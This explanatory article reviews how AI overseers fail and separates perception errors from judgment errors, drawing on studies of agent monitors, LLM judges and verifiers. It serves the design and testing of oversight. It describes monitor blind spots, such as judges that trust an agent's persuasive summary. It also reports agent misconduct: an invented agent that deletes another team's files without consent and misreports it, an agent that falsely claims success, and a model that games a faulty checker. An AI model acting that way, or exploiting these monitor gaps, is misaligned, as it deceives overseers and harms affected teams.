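# Separating perception from judgment in AI overseers

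## What an AI overseer observes and what it decides

An AI overseer is a model, program or person that examines what an AI system wrote or did and returns a verdict, such as correct or incorrect, success or failure, or allow or block. Researchers also call overseers judges, monitors, verifiers or critics, mostly depending on their field. Many overseers now watch agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by running commands, browsing websites or editing files. An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its observations, actions and messages during a task. The overseer has to establish what happened from some part of that trajectory and then decide whether it was acceptable. It can get one of these steps wrong even when it gets the other right.

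### Who oversees, and from what evidence

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google's browser uses a model, a program and a person to check its AI agent. A separate language model vetoes any action that does not serve the user's stated goal. A fixed program compares the agent's next website with a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and if the site is on the list, the user has to confirm.

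Checking programs are inexpensive to run and predictable, but they work only within narrow limits. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers, such as programs that compare a final answer with an answer key and test suites that run the code a model wrote. A checker that only matches text can reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2".

People can handle cases that no rule covers, but their attention fades. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions where one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than real users because the code wasn't theirs, and Anthropic has a stake in the result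 because it makes the automatic classifier that did better in the same comparison. Still, real users approve 97% of permission prompts.

Language models can apply written criteria to open-ended material faster than any human reviewer can. What they are given to read varies widely. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three overseers of web agents: the WebVoyager evaluator, WebJudge and the paper's own Universal Verifier. Overseers that approve live actions often read less. Two examples are Chrome's critic and the classifier in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

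| Overseer | What it reads | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager evaluator | Screenshots (by default the last 30 if there are more) and the agent's final answer | The history of actions |
| WebJudge | Up to five screenshots that a model rated most relevant, and all actions | The final answer |
| Universal Verifier | The most relevant screenshots for each criterion, all actions and the final answer | Screenshots that bear on no criterion |
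| Claude Code's classifier | The user's messages and the agent's commands | The agent's own prose and the output of its commands |
| Chrome's critic | Metadata about the proposed action | Unfiltered web content |

*AgentRewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for judges of web agents, describes inputs that range from a bare list of actions to another language model's summary of what the agent observed. Some overseers also read the chain of thought, the working text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), this can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. Anthropic, however, removes the agent's prose from its classifier's input so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes command outputs because they may contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier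 sometimes cannot tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job or made it up.

The most direct use of a verdict is to stop an action before it happens. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions by its coding agent, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may act freely. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and denied 7. OpenAI keeps the reviewer separate because training the main agent to finish tasks puts pressure on it to treat approval requests as obstacles.

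People also compare agents using scores computed from verdicts. Rosset and colleagues report that an agent called Fara-7B succeeded on 74.6% of WebVoyager tasks according to the benchmark's own evaluator, but on 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier. Nobody labelled all of those runs by hand, so the gap alone doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth. On two smaller hand-labelled sets, however, the Universal Verifier agreed with people more often.

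The third use is training. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers turn verdicts into rewards and use them to filter training data. A wrong verdict used this way changes the model itself. In one controlled experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

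### The record and the standard

In an invented case, a user tells a coding agent to clear the temporary files of a project called Heron. Heron keeps these files in its own folder, /heron/tmp, and in /shared/heron-cache, where a mapping team at the same company stores map tiles. The agent deletes both folders without asking anyone and reports that it has removed Heron's temporary files. Company policy allows an agent to delete a project's own files, but deleting a folder that several teams use requires each team's consent. The overseer should reject what the agent did.

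The perception stage is the part of oversight that establishes what happened. It hands over a record, a written statement of the events:

> The agent deleted /heron/tmp and /shared/heron-cache. The mapping team kept files in /shared/heron-cache. Nobody asked the mapping team.

The standard is the rule, policy, rubric or user instruction that applies, here the company's policy on deletion. The judgment stage compares the record with the standard and returns the verdict. If *e* is the evidence that reaches the overseer and *s* is the standard, then the record is *r* = P(*e*) and the verdict is *v* = J(*r*, *s*). A grounding check tests whether the source or log supports a statement that refers to it. Checking the first sentence of the record means finding two commands in the log. The last sentence is harder to check, because only a complete log can show that nobody asked.

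In many overseers, a single model reads the log and the policy together and returns a verdict without writing a record. You et al. give the general form as *ŷ* = J(*x*, *C*), where *x* is the thing under evaluation and *C* is the context. They count both rubrics and partial traces of the agent's work as context, so *C* can contain both the standard and some of the evidence. The model still has to get the events right and apply the policy correctly, but an outsider sees only the verdict and any explanation the model gives.

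### Four ways to approve the deletion

Suppose a length limit cuts the log off after the first deletion. The overseer reads about /heron/tmp, rightly finds nothing wrong there, and approves. This is a case of missing evidence, because the overseer never received the deciding fact. An uncut log can have the same gap. You et al. point out that the text a judge receives often leaves out workspace files, database records and the state of a screen. Heron's log, for example, might show the second deletion but not who used the folder.

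Now suppose the overseer receives the whole log, including a file listing that names the mapping team as owner of most of the files. It sees "heron" in the path and assumes the folder belongs to the project. This is a misreading, meaning that the overseer received the deciding fact but misunderstood it. Agents make the same mistake, and an overseer that repeats it adds no protection. Anthropic's list of causes of dangerous actions includes an agent thinking that a shared resource exists only for testing.

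An overseer that works in several steps can also lose a fact between steps. *EVIDENT* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes a run on which the judges and the human annotators disagreed. The judge's extraction step had left a photograph's visual details out of the text it passed on, so the later steps could not check claims that the screenshot supported. Sending more screenshots would not have fixed this, because the overseer had already received the evidence and lost it in its perception stage.

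The third failure, unused evidence, is easy to miss. The overseer can state a fact correctly when asked but does not use it in its verdict. Here, it approved the deletion because it relied on the agent's summary that only Heron's files had been deleted. Yet when someone asks whose files were in /shared/heron-cache, it correctly answers that they were the mapping team's.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied judges that compare answers about images. They counted an error when a judge scored an answer with a false claim about the image at least as high as the correct answer. To classify the errors, they asked the judge directly about the image and compared its reply with facts that people had verified. A wrong reply meant the judge had misperceived the image, and a right one meant it had perceived the image correctly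 but still accepted the false claim. Qwen2.5-VL-7B made errors of the first kind on 14.0% of comparisons and of the second kind on 16.4%. For Flex-Judge-VL-7B, the figures were 9.4% and 14.1%. Both models are small, and a right reply to a direct question is only a proxy for what the judge perceived while scoring.

Finally, the overseer may have a correct record and use all of it, but misapply the standard for what is acceptable. For example, it may know that the agent deleted another team's files without asking, but rule that temporary files don't need their owner's consent, even though the policy requires consent.

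### Why the repair depends on the failure

A longer log, or a look at the file system, would supply the missing evidence. Anthropic added evidence of this kind when it began showing its classifier the current state of a code repository before any command that could discard unsaved work. The designer might fix the misread path with a more capable reader, a narrower question or a tool that looks up the folder's owner. None of this helps an overseer that can already name the owner and approves anyway. For that overseer, the designer could withhold the agent's summary or require the verdict to follow from the record. An overseer that misapplies the standard needs a clearer policy or better instruction in applying it.

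Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, shows how a repair can fail when it targets the wrong fault. Xu studied judges that check claims against evidence and may answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". On claims that the dataset marked as conflicting, four judges picked a side 21.3% to 48.0% of the time. When Xu asked afresh whether the evidence pointed both ways, two of the judges identified the conflict on about two thirds of the claims they had got wrong. Retrieving more documents could not have fixed those verdicts, because the judges already had the conflicting evidence. More documents might well fix a verdict that picks a side when there is no evidence. The rates depend on the dataset's labels, which Xu tried to re-audit but could not finish checking.

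A stronger model does not fix every error either. The reason involves two kinds of wrong verdict. In a missed failure, the overseer accepts something it should have rejected, as in every version of the Heron case so far. In a false alarm, it rejects something acceptable, which would have happened if the agent had deleted only /heron/tmp and the overseer had mistaken that folder for a shared one. Papers use "false positive" for both. Rosset and colleagues and Gupta and Joshi use "positive" to mean success, so their false positives are missed failures, while Anthropic uses it to mean danger, so its false positives are false alarms.

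Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 in the WebVoyager evaluator and tested it on 140 trajectories. The change mostly made the evaluator stricter. It missed 10% of the failed runs, down from 45%, but raised false alarms on 44% of the successful ones, up from 24%. Overall accuracy rose only from 67% to 70%.

### Where perception ends

Sorting failures this way requires a boundary between perception and judgment. As a working test, a question belongs to perception if people who disagree about the policy should still answer it alike. Suppose one manager thinks agents may clear any temporary folder and another wants them to ask first. Both should give the same answer to "Which folders did the agent delete?" and to "Did the mapping team have files there?" They may disagree on "Should the agent have asked?", so that question belongs to judgment. They may also disagree about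 who used the folder if one of them misread the listing, but that question still belongs to perception because their views on policy give them no reason to answer it differently.

The test is harder to apply to consent. Suppose the agent had written to the mapping team, falsely claimed that a backup existed, and received a yes. Two people could agree on every message and still disagree on whether the team consented. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) found that ordinary intuition differs widely from the dominant philosophical account, and that laypeople, unlike most legal theorists, believe consent is compatible with fraud.

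Intent is also hard to separate from evaluation. In a well-known experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, recounted in *Moral judgment as information processing*, a chief executive starts a profitable programme and says that its effect on the environment does not matter. Most people call the effect intentional if it harms the environment and unintentional if it helps. The executive's stated attitude is the same in both stories, so people's answers to a seemingly factual question depend on how they evaluate the outcome. *The Dual Process model* describes this finding as highly robust and says it has been replicated across scenarios and age groups. The experiments concern people judging other people, and a language model might behave differently.

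One way to reduce the strain is to record only words and acts (who wrote what, and before which command) and leave "consented" and "intended" to the judgment stage. Anthropic's classifier instructions instead treat working out what a user authorised as interpretation, like working out what a command does, and keep both separate from the policy that customers can edit. In most of the missed failures that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. Whether these count as failures of perception or misapplied standards depends on whether consent is treated as a fact in the transcript or a conclusion drawn from it.

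Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) divide the errors differently in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguishing judgment error from judgment bias. A judge makes a judgment error when it misestimates the quality of an answer because it lacks knowledge or reasoning ability, for example by preferring an answer that gives the square root of 36 as 7. A judgment bias is a systematic shift in verdicts caused by something irrelevant, such as length, a confident tone or the order of the answers, while the quality stays the same.

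Both kinds of error can arise at either stage. An overseer that mistakes the shared folder for Heron's own makes a judgment error in this sense, even though the failure was in perception. So does one that reasons badly from the consent policy. An overseer has a bias if it approves because the agent's summary sounds confident, when a plainer summary of the same events would have led it to reject. Varying the tone while holding the events fixed can expose that bias, but it won't show whether the overseer misidentified the folder's owner or knew the owner and approved because of the summary anyway. Those two faults need different fixes.

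## Finding which stage caused a wrong verdict

In the Heron case, an overseer that never saw the second deletion and one that misunderstood the consent policy return the same wrong verdict. To tell them apart, an investigator can read the case and assign a cause (root-cause coding), ask the overseer about the deciding fact on its own (the direct question), or replace one stage's output with a correct version and check whether the verdict changes (substitution). Coding needs only stored cases. Substitution requires running the overseer again, but it is the only method that tests a repair.

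### Root-cause coding

To classify a wrong verdict by the stage that caused it, a coder needs the evidence that reached the overseer, the standard, the correct verdict and any explanation the overseer gave. Ideally, two people code the same cases separately, because their disagreements show which categories are too vague.

Coding works best for missing evidence, because the coder only has to check whether the exact input the overseer received contained the second deletion, without interpreting anything the overseer wrote. A coder who opens the full log instead of the cut one the overseer received will find the deletion and wrongly conclude that the overseer misread it. Overseers that work in several steps also leave intermediate text to inspect. In the *EVIDENT* case, that text showed that the extraction step had dropped the photograph's details.

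If the deciding fact did reach the overseer, the coder has little evidence besides the overseer's explanation. For example, the overseer might write, "Approved, because the agent removed only Heron's temporary files." That explanation could have any of three causes: the overseer misread the folder's path, it understood the file listing but repeated the agent's summary anyway, or it approved for some other reason and produced the explanation afterwards.

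*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether judges' explanations change with things that should not matter. The judges were five small open models that compared pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win. The researchers labelled one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older software. Without changing the texts, they then swapped the labels or used a credible-looking badge that carried no information.

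When a judge's verdict stayed the same, its explanation still changed, by about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). That score counts any change in wording, including harmless rephrasing. But the wording also leaned towards the label in about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's, compared with 10% or less for the other three models. The study covers only summaries and gives no confidence intervals. Still, if a judge's reasons can change while its verdict and the evidence stay fixed, a coder should treat those reasons as a lead to follow up. A table of coded causes has the same weakness wherever the coders relied on explanations.

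Researchers have coded human errors in a similar way. In *Sources of situation awareness errors in aviation*, Jones and Endsley (1996) sorted errors from incident reports by whether the crew had failed to perceive information (about 76%), understand it (20%), or project what would happen next (3%). *Situation Awareness-Oriented Patient Monitoring with Visual Patient Technology* reports that perception also accounts for the largest share in anaesthesia, at 42%. Both figures cover only errors of situation awareness, which exclude cases where someone understood the situation and then made a bad decision, so they don't show that perception fails more often than judgment.

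### Radiologists' eye movements

People are also bad at reporting their own perception. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked. An eye tracker avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on memory.

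In 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody used eye tracking to study clinicians who were searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round spots that can be cancer. They sorted each missed nodule by how long the clinician had looked at it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives the thresholds:

| Type of error | What the eyes did | Share of misses |
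|---|---|---|
| Search | Never settled on the nodule | About 30% |
| Recognition | Settled within 2.8 degrees of it for less than 600 milliseconds | About 25% |
| Decision | Settled within 2.8 degrees of it for longer than that | About 45% |

A later study found even fewer failures of search. For *Detection or decision errors?* (2004), Manning, Ethell and Donovan tracked the eyes of four radiologists and found that they had looked at every nodule they missed, for 3.1 seconds on average. In 65% of the misses, the gaze lasted more than a second, which the researchers took as a sign of failed interpretation. But the share of each type of error depends on the task. When people searched for faint letters in a laboratory experiment that Wu and Wolfe review, search errors were the most common type.

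Most "decision errors" are probably failures of perception, despite the name. Two doctors who disagree about when to treat a nodule should still agree on whether the X-ray shows one. Manning and colleagues suggest that nodules may look too much like normal anatomy. Sorting errors by gaze length also requires inference, because a long gaze shows that a spot held the radiologist's attention but not what the radiologist took it to be.

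Although a language model has no gaze to track, an investigator can question it about the same evidence as often as needed, each time in a new conversation where it has no memory of the earlier ones.

### Asking about the deciding fact

For Heron, the direct question is "Who owned the files in /shared/heron-cache?" The investigator gives the overseer everything it had when it reached its verdict, including the agent's summary. A wrong answer suggests that the overseer misread the evidence. If the answer is right, the investigator can ask about the standard: "May an agent delete a folder that another team uses without asking that team?" If the overseer gets this wrong, it probably misapplied the policy. If it answers both questions correctly but still approves the deletion, it more likely failed to use the evidence in its verdict.

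Park and colleagues, whose study of image judges the previous section introduced, define the two faults formally. Let *v* be the image and π\*(*v*) the facts about it that people have verified. Let π_J(*v*) be what the judge itself perceives, and π_r(*v*) what an answer *r* claims about the image. The judge gives each answer a score *s*. It makes an error when it fails to score a visually false answer *r*_f below the correct answer *r*_c:

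*s*(*r*_f) ≥ *s*(*r*_c), where π_{r_f}(*v*) ≠ π\*(*v*)

What the judge perceived decides the type:

- **Insufficient perceptual capability:** π_J(*v*) ≠ π\*(*v*). The judge has the image wrong too. This is a misreading.
- **Response-anchored judgment:** π_J(*v*) = π\*(*v*). The judge has the image right but goes along with the answer's description. This is unused evidence.

The judge's reply to the direct question stands in for π_J(*v*).

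The comparison works only if the two answers differ solely in their visual claims. To make such pairs for training, the researchers started with an answer that matched the known truth. A model listed three to six visible details, such as counts, colours or positions, that mattered to the question but were not mentioned in it. The model then rewrote the answer with some of those details changed, keeping the format, level of detail and logic the same. For example, it might change a count of six cubes to five, then correctly add two as the original answer did. The researchers discarded any rewrite that still reached the right final answer.

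Other versions combined the false visual details with faulty reasoning. Existing judges distinguished these from the correct answers more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy fell by over 10% when only the visual details were wrong. A test with carelessly altered answers would therefore have overstated how well the judges check images, because a judge can spot bad reasoning without looking at the picture.

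On the matched pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B made errors on 30.5% of comparisons and Flex-Judge-VL-7B on 23.5%. More than half of each judge's errors were anchoring errors, in which the judge could state the fact that should have changed its scores. The researchers trained the Flex judge to rank correct answers above altered ones. Its misperception errors fell from 9.4% of comparisons to 6.7% and its anchoring errors from 14.1% to 7.6%, so the training helped most where the judge could already state the relevant fact.

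These splits may overstate how much evidence the judges left unused, because a direct question can improve perception. Looking for anything wrong in a long log is harder than looking up the owner of one folder, and the question about Heron's cache reveals both which folder to check and that ownership matters. The overseer might have misread the file listing when it gave its verdict and read it correctly only when asked, yet its right answer would count as unused evidence. Park and colleagues did not test for this effect. Lucky guesses also inflate the figures, while occasional slips in answering lower them. A wrong answer is therefore stronger evidence that the overseer misread the log than a right answer is that it noticed the evidence and failed to use it.

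There is some evidence that one question can affect the answer to the next. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had language-model judges rate explanations of why someone's request had been denied. In a single prompt, they rated whether the reasons were true, whether changing the facts named would get the request allowed, and how good the explanation was. The study scored each rating by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen explanation whose advice would work gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen one whose advice would fail, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One judge, Luna, scored 0.94 on quality when asked all three questions together but 0.89 when asked about quality alone, so part of its apparent skill came from the preceding question. A quality rating is not a report of a fact, so we can't use this result to estimate how far off the image judges' figures are.

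The wording of the question also matters. The judges in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 when asked whether the reasons were correct, and those ratings barely separated advice that worked from advice that didn't. Luna did far better when asked about the specific outcome, with an AUROC of 0.96. "Was the agent's summary accurate?" is likely to be a poor probe for the same reason. An open question about the owner is better, especially if the investigator mixes it with questions about other folders so that it doesn't stand out. Asking the same questions about cases the overseer got right also helps. If the overseer names the owner just as often in those cases, trouble identifying owners probably doesn't distinguish the wrong verdicts from the right ones.

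### Substituting a correct record or judgment

Substitution replaces one stage at a time, so the investigator doesn't have to infer what the overseer perceived. To test perception, the investigator gives the overseer a record that people have checked against the full evidence and lets it reach a verdict. To test judgment, the investigator has people apply the standard to the overseer's own record, mistakes included. These people must not see the log, or they will correct the record. Replacing the verdict itself with the right one would not locate the fault, because it would remove the error whichever stage caused it.

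Suppose an overseer writes a record before each verdict, and an investigator tries every combination on the same cases. The error rates, invented for illustration, are:

| | Overseer's own judgment | Reference judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer's own record** | 30% | 22% |
| **Verified record** | 12% | 0% |

The last cell is zero because the correct verdict is, by definition, what the reference judgment makes of a verified record.

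The share of the 30% error rate credited to perception depends on which stage the designer repairs first, and both ways of calculating it are correct. If the designer repairs perception first, errors fall to 12%, which credits perception with 18 points and leaves 12 for judgment. If the designer repairs judgment first, errors fall to 22%, which credits judgment with 8 points and leaves 22 for perception.

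Some wrong verdicts involve errors in both perception and judgment. Suppose the overseer thinks /shared/heron-cache belongs to Heron and also thinks that nobody needs consent to delete temporary files. If only the ownership record is corrected, the overseer still approves the deletion because it sees no need for consent. If only its reading of the policy is corrected, it still approves because it thinks the files are Heron's own. It reaches the right verdict only when both errors are corrected.

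In the simplest breakdown of these figures, 18 cases in every 100 have only a perception fault, 8 have only a judgment fault, and 4 have both. The 4 shared cases remain wrong after the first repair, so the second repair gets the credit for them, whichever stage it fixes. Averaging over the two orders, which gives what game theorists call the Shapley value, splits the shared cases equally and assigns 20 points to perception and 10 to judgment. This is a fair way to describe where the errors come from, but it overstates what a designer should expect to gain from repairing only one stage, which for perception is 18 points.

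Faults can also cancel out. Suppose the agent deletes only /heron/tmp, which the policy allows. The overseer mistakes the folder for a shared one but also believes that temporary files need no consent, so it happens to be right when it approves. If the designer corrects only the overseer's reading of the policy, the overseer will raise a false alarm. Such cases don't show up in an overall error rate, so the investigator should keep the result of every combination for every case, including those where the verdict was already right.

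Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, used substitution on a system that wrote captions for images. One component listed the objects and activities in the image, another turned the list into possible captions without seeing the image, and a third picked the best caption. Paid workers corrected one component's output, the researchers fed the correction back into the system, and other workers rated the result. On 1,000 images, the share of satisfactory captions changed as follows:

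| Component that workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Caption picker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the visual detector to matter most, but correcting the caption picker helped more. Even a perfect picker would be limited by the captions it received. For 19.2% of the images, most workers found none of the ten captions suitable. An overseer's judgment stage is limited in the same way when its record lacks the deciding fact.

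Some corrections made the captions worse. For one image of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers fixed the list, the language model treated a bear in glasses as unlikely and wrote about a person instead. Correcting the activities alone slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, to 57.1%. The full set of corrections and ratings cost $1,850, which most teams that run an overseer could afford.

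Substitution is harder with an overseer that reads the log and the policy together and never writes a record. A verified record may correct its facts, but it is also shorter than the log and may leave out the agent's persuasive summary, and either difference could change the verdict. For a fair comparison, the designer first has the overseer write its own record and judge from that, then has it judge from the verified record. The two runs then differ only in what the record contains. If judging from its own record already corrects many verdicts, that step is itself a repair.

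The summary also affects whether a failure to use evidence looks like a perception fault or a judgment fault. If an overseer relied on the summary over the log, it may reach the right verdict once the investigator supplies the verified record and removes the summary, and its error will look like a perception fault. If the investigator leaves the summary in, the overseer may keep relying on it, and the same error will look like a judgment fault. Running the test with and without the summary shows this difference.

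The verified record can also reveal too much. If a record is only three sentences long and includes the fact that nobody asked the mapping team, it is almost obvious that consent is the issue. The people who write these records should not know the correct verdict, and they should include the ordinary events of the task along with the deciding one.

### Working through a pile of wrong verdicts

Someone with a few hundred wrong verdicts can combine the methods, starting with the cheapest. It makes sense to draw a random sample and keep missed failures apart from false alarms, since the two may have different causes. For each case:

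1. **Check that the verdict is wrong.** Have someone compare the full evidence with the standard. If informed people disagree about the right verdict, set the case aside, because the standard itself may be unclear.
2. **Look for the deciding fact in the exact input.** If it isn't there, the cause is missing evidence. If a multi-step overseer received it, check whether a later step dropped it, which is a perception fault.
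3. **Ask about the fact in a fresh conversation.** Use an open question and repeat it a few times. Mostly wrong answers point to a misreading. Mostly right answers leave the cause open.
4. **Run the overseer on a verified record without the agent's summary.** Do this even for the misreadings. If the verdict stays wrong, the overseer is misapplying the standard, and a case that also failed the direct question needs both repairs. If the verdict becomes right after a right answer in step 3, the likely cause is unused evidence, or a misreading that the question itself corrected.
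5. **Put the summary back and run it again.** If the wrong verdict returns, the summary is at least part of the problem.

Before choosing a repair, the investigator should test it on a sample of correct verdicts as well as the wrong ones, to see how many new errors it would cause. The investigator also can't calculate the overseer's overall error rate from wrong verdicts alone. That requires a test set that includes acceptable behaviour.

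## What studies of wrong verdicts have found

Studies in several settings have reached different answers about whether perception or judgment causes more wrong verdicts. Judges of very long videos mostly fail because the deciding fact never reaches them. A verifier that can search an agent's whole log reaches different verdicts from people mostly because it interprets its instructions differently. Judges of single images often give wrong verdicts even though they can state the deciding fact. Much of the difference between these findings comes from what each overseer could see and how the researchers chose which errors to count.

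### Searching 100 hours of video

*PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026) tested 17 models as judges of answers about video collections of about 100 hours each. Every question depends on two moments in different parts of a collection, and the judge must choose the better of two answers. The best judge, Gemini-3.7-Flash, chose correctly 75.4% of the time. On a sample of 152 pairs, people agreed with the intended choice 93.0% of the time.

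No judge can take in 100 hours of video at once, so a search program ranks 30-second clips by how closely they match the question, takes two frames from each of the top 64, and passes them to the judge with the clips' sound or transcript. Islam and Song examined 100 pairs that the four strongest judges got wrong and looked for the point where the deciding evidence was lost.

In about 61% of the cases, the search never returned the right clip. In another 15%, it returned the clip, but the sampled frames missed the moment that mattered. One documentary, for example, briefly showed the label "spiny dogfish", but no sampled frame included it, so all four judges relied on the transcript, which named a different species in an unrelated passage. In total, about 76% of the errors came from missing evidence.

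Misreadings accounted for only about 6% of the wrong verdicts. In one of them, three judges chose the wrong account of a thermometer reading, although a frame clearly showed the display. Islam and Song attributed about 2% to faulty benchmark labels.

The remaining 16%, labeled reasoning errors, are harder to classify. In one case, the worse answer described a purple plant and a child, neither of which appeared in the frame the judges received, yet all four judges preferred that answer. They may have overlooked the mismatch, which would be a misreading. Or they may have noticed it but not used it, or decided that the other answer's mistakes were more serious.

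In a second experiment, Islam and Song gave three other judges material from only the two segments that contained the evidence, about an hour of video. Accuracy rose from 67.5% to 73.6% for Qwen-3.7-Flash, from 59.5% to 63.9% for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite and from 59.7% to 62.9% for Gemma-4-26B-A4B. These gains amount to about 19%, 11% and 8% of each judge's original errors, so it would be wrong to conclude that perfect search would remove 61% of the errors.

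The shortfall is partly because these judges were weaker than the four whose errors the researchers examined, and because the sampled frames could still miss the right moment within the hour. The coding method also matters, because the researchers' case studies attribute each error to the first step that lost the evidence. If a judge never received a frame that it would have misread anyway, the error still counts as a failed search, even though better search alone won't fix it.

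The shares also reflect how Islam and Song built the benchmark, so they aren't general rates. A model wrote a correct answer to each question and then four worse versions with increasingly serious visual errors, such as a wrong colour or gesture. The researchers rejected questions that a model could answer from the transcripts alone, and sets of answers that two models both ranked correctly without the video. From the remaining pairs of answers, they kept only those that at least one of two weak judges got wrong.

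The two answers in a pair therefore differ only in what a viewer would see, so a judge that never receives the right frame has little other evidence for choosing between them. The judge also has little room to misapply the standard, because the better answer is the one with milder visual errors. Whether an agent needed permission is a much less settled question, and PlaylistEval can't show how often an overseer would get it wrong.

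### Persistent errors in judging phone agents

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 runs in which AI agents used Android apps, and had people label each a success or a failure. They tested five existing judge designs with each of two models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. For each model, they examined the runs that at least four of the five designs got wrong.

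With GPT-5-mini, 30 of these 48 persistent errors were false alarms and 18 were missed failures. With Qwen, 7 of the 78 were false alarms and 71 were missed failures. Only 22 runs appear in both sets. On the hardest runs, the same designs were too strict with GPT-5-mini and far too lenient with Qwen.

Wang and colleagues assigned each error one of seven causes. The last column sorts these causes into the four kinds of failure:

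| Cause | Verdict | GPT-5-mini | Qwen | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-frame anchoring: the judge relied on the final screenshot | False alarm | 12 | 1 | Missing evidence, misreading or unused evidence |
| Unfamiliar success state: the judge demanded more than the task did | False alarm | 9 | 4 | Misapplied standard |
| Invisible state change: no screenshot showed the result | False alarm | 7 | 1 | Missing evidence |
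| Verification gap: no screenshot confirmed an irreversible action | False alarm | 2 | 1 | Missing evidence or misapplied standard |
| Surface UI match: the screen merely resembled the goal | Missed failure | 8 | 17 | Misreading or misapplied standard |
| Partial completion: the agent did only part of the task | Missed failure | 5 | 27 | Misreading or misapplied standard |
| Constraint violation: the agent broke a condition such as "nearest" | Missed failure | 5 | 27 | Any of the four |

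Only two of the causes, unfamiliar success states and invisible state changes, point fairly clearly to one kind of failure. In an example of the first, the task was "Start chatting in message". The agent opened a new conversation, which the benchmark counts as success, but the judges required a sent message. In an example of the second, an agent added songs to a queue through a menu but never opened the queue, so no screenshot showed the queued songs. These two causes cover 16 of the 48 errors with GPT-5-mini and 5 of the 78 with Qwen. A further probe is needed to tell which kind of failure caused the rest.

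The explanation for last-frame anchoring depends on what each judge received. In one run, the agent created a folder and then moved to another screen. Two of the five designs get only the final screenshot, though one of them also reads a summary of the steps. The other three get the whole sequence. At least four designs failed on every persistent error, so at least two of those three must have failed too, even though they had more than the last screen.

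A judge can miss a constraint violation because of an error in perception as well as a failure to apply the user's conditions. One task was to find the nearest parking lot, and the judges accepted a run in which the agent opened a lot that wasn't the nearest. A judge might have ignored the word "nearest", or it might have mistaken this lot for the nearest because it misread the map or never received the distances. *VeriCUA* (2026), a study of verifiers for agents that use computers, describes a similar run in which a map showed a closer park 18 steps before the end. Two of three judges passed that run.

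Asking directly "Which lots were closer?" and "Does the task require the nearest one?" would help to separate these explanations. The same approach works for partial completion. In one run, an agent typed a note in a text editor but didn't save it. The judge may have missed the sign that the draft was unsaved, or it may have treated typing the note as enough.

The categories may also exaggerate the difference between the two models, because Wang and colleagues defined last-frame anchoring only for false alarms. Ignoring an early screenshot that proves success counts as last-frame anchoring, but ignoring one that proves failure, as the judges in the park case may have done, counts as constraint violation or another cause of missed failures. The same habit of ignoring early screenshots can therefore get a label that suggests perception in the first case and judgment in the second.

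Two raters independently sorted a sample of 30 errors and agreed on 29. This shows that people can use the categories consistently, but not that the categories identify the faulty stage. The raters also relied partly on the judges' explanations, which Tapwal and colleagues showed to be unreliable.

Persistent errors are also an unrepresentative sample of wrong verdicts. With GPT-5-mini, even the most accurate of the five designs got about 88 runs wrong, nearly twice the number of persistent errors. An error counts as persistent only if four designs fail, which excludes most errors that arise because one design shows the judge too little. The counts therefore probably understate how often missing evidence causes wrong verdicts.

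### Judges that believe the agent

*AgentRewardBench* gives examples of four kinds of error that GPT-4o judges make when evaluating web agents, but doesn't count how often each occurs. In two of the four, the judge accepts something false that the agent wrote. Across the whole benchmark, at least 30% of the runs that each of the 12 judges accepted had failed.

In a "grounding mismatch", the agent misreads the screen, and a judge without screenshots lacks the evidence to detect the error. One user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened an item from the first row but wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this claim.

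Errors attributed to "misleading agent reasoning" are harder to classify. In one example, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but claimed to have succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. The judge may have misread or failed to use an unfiltered page in its input, or the input may not have shown whether the page was filtered.

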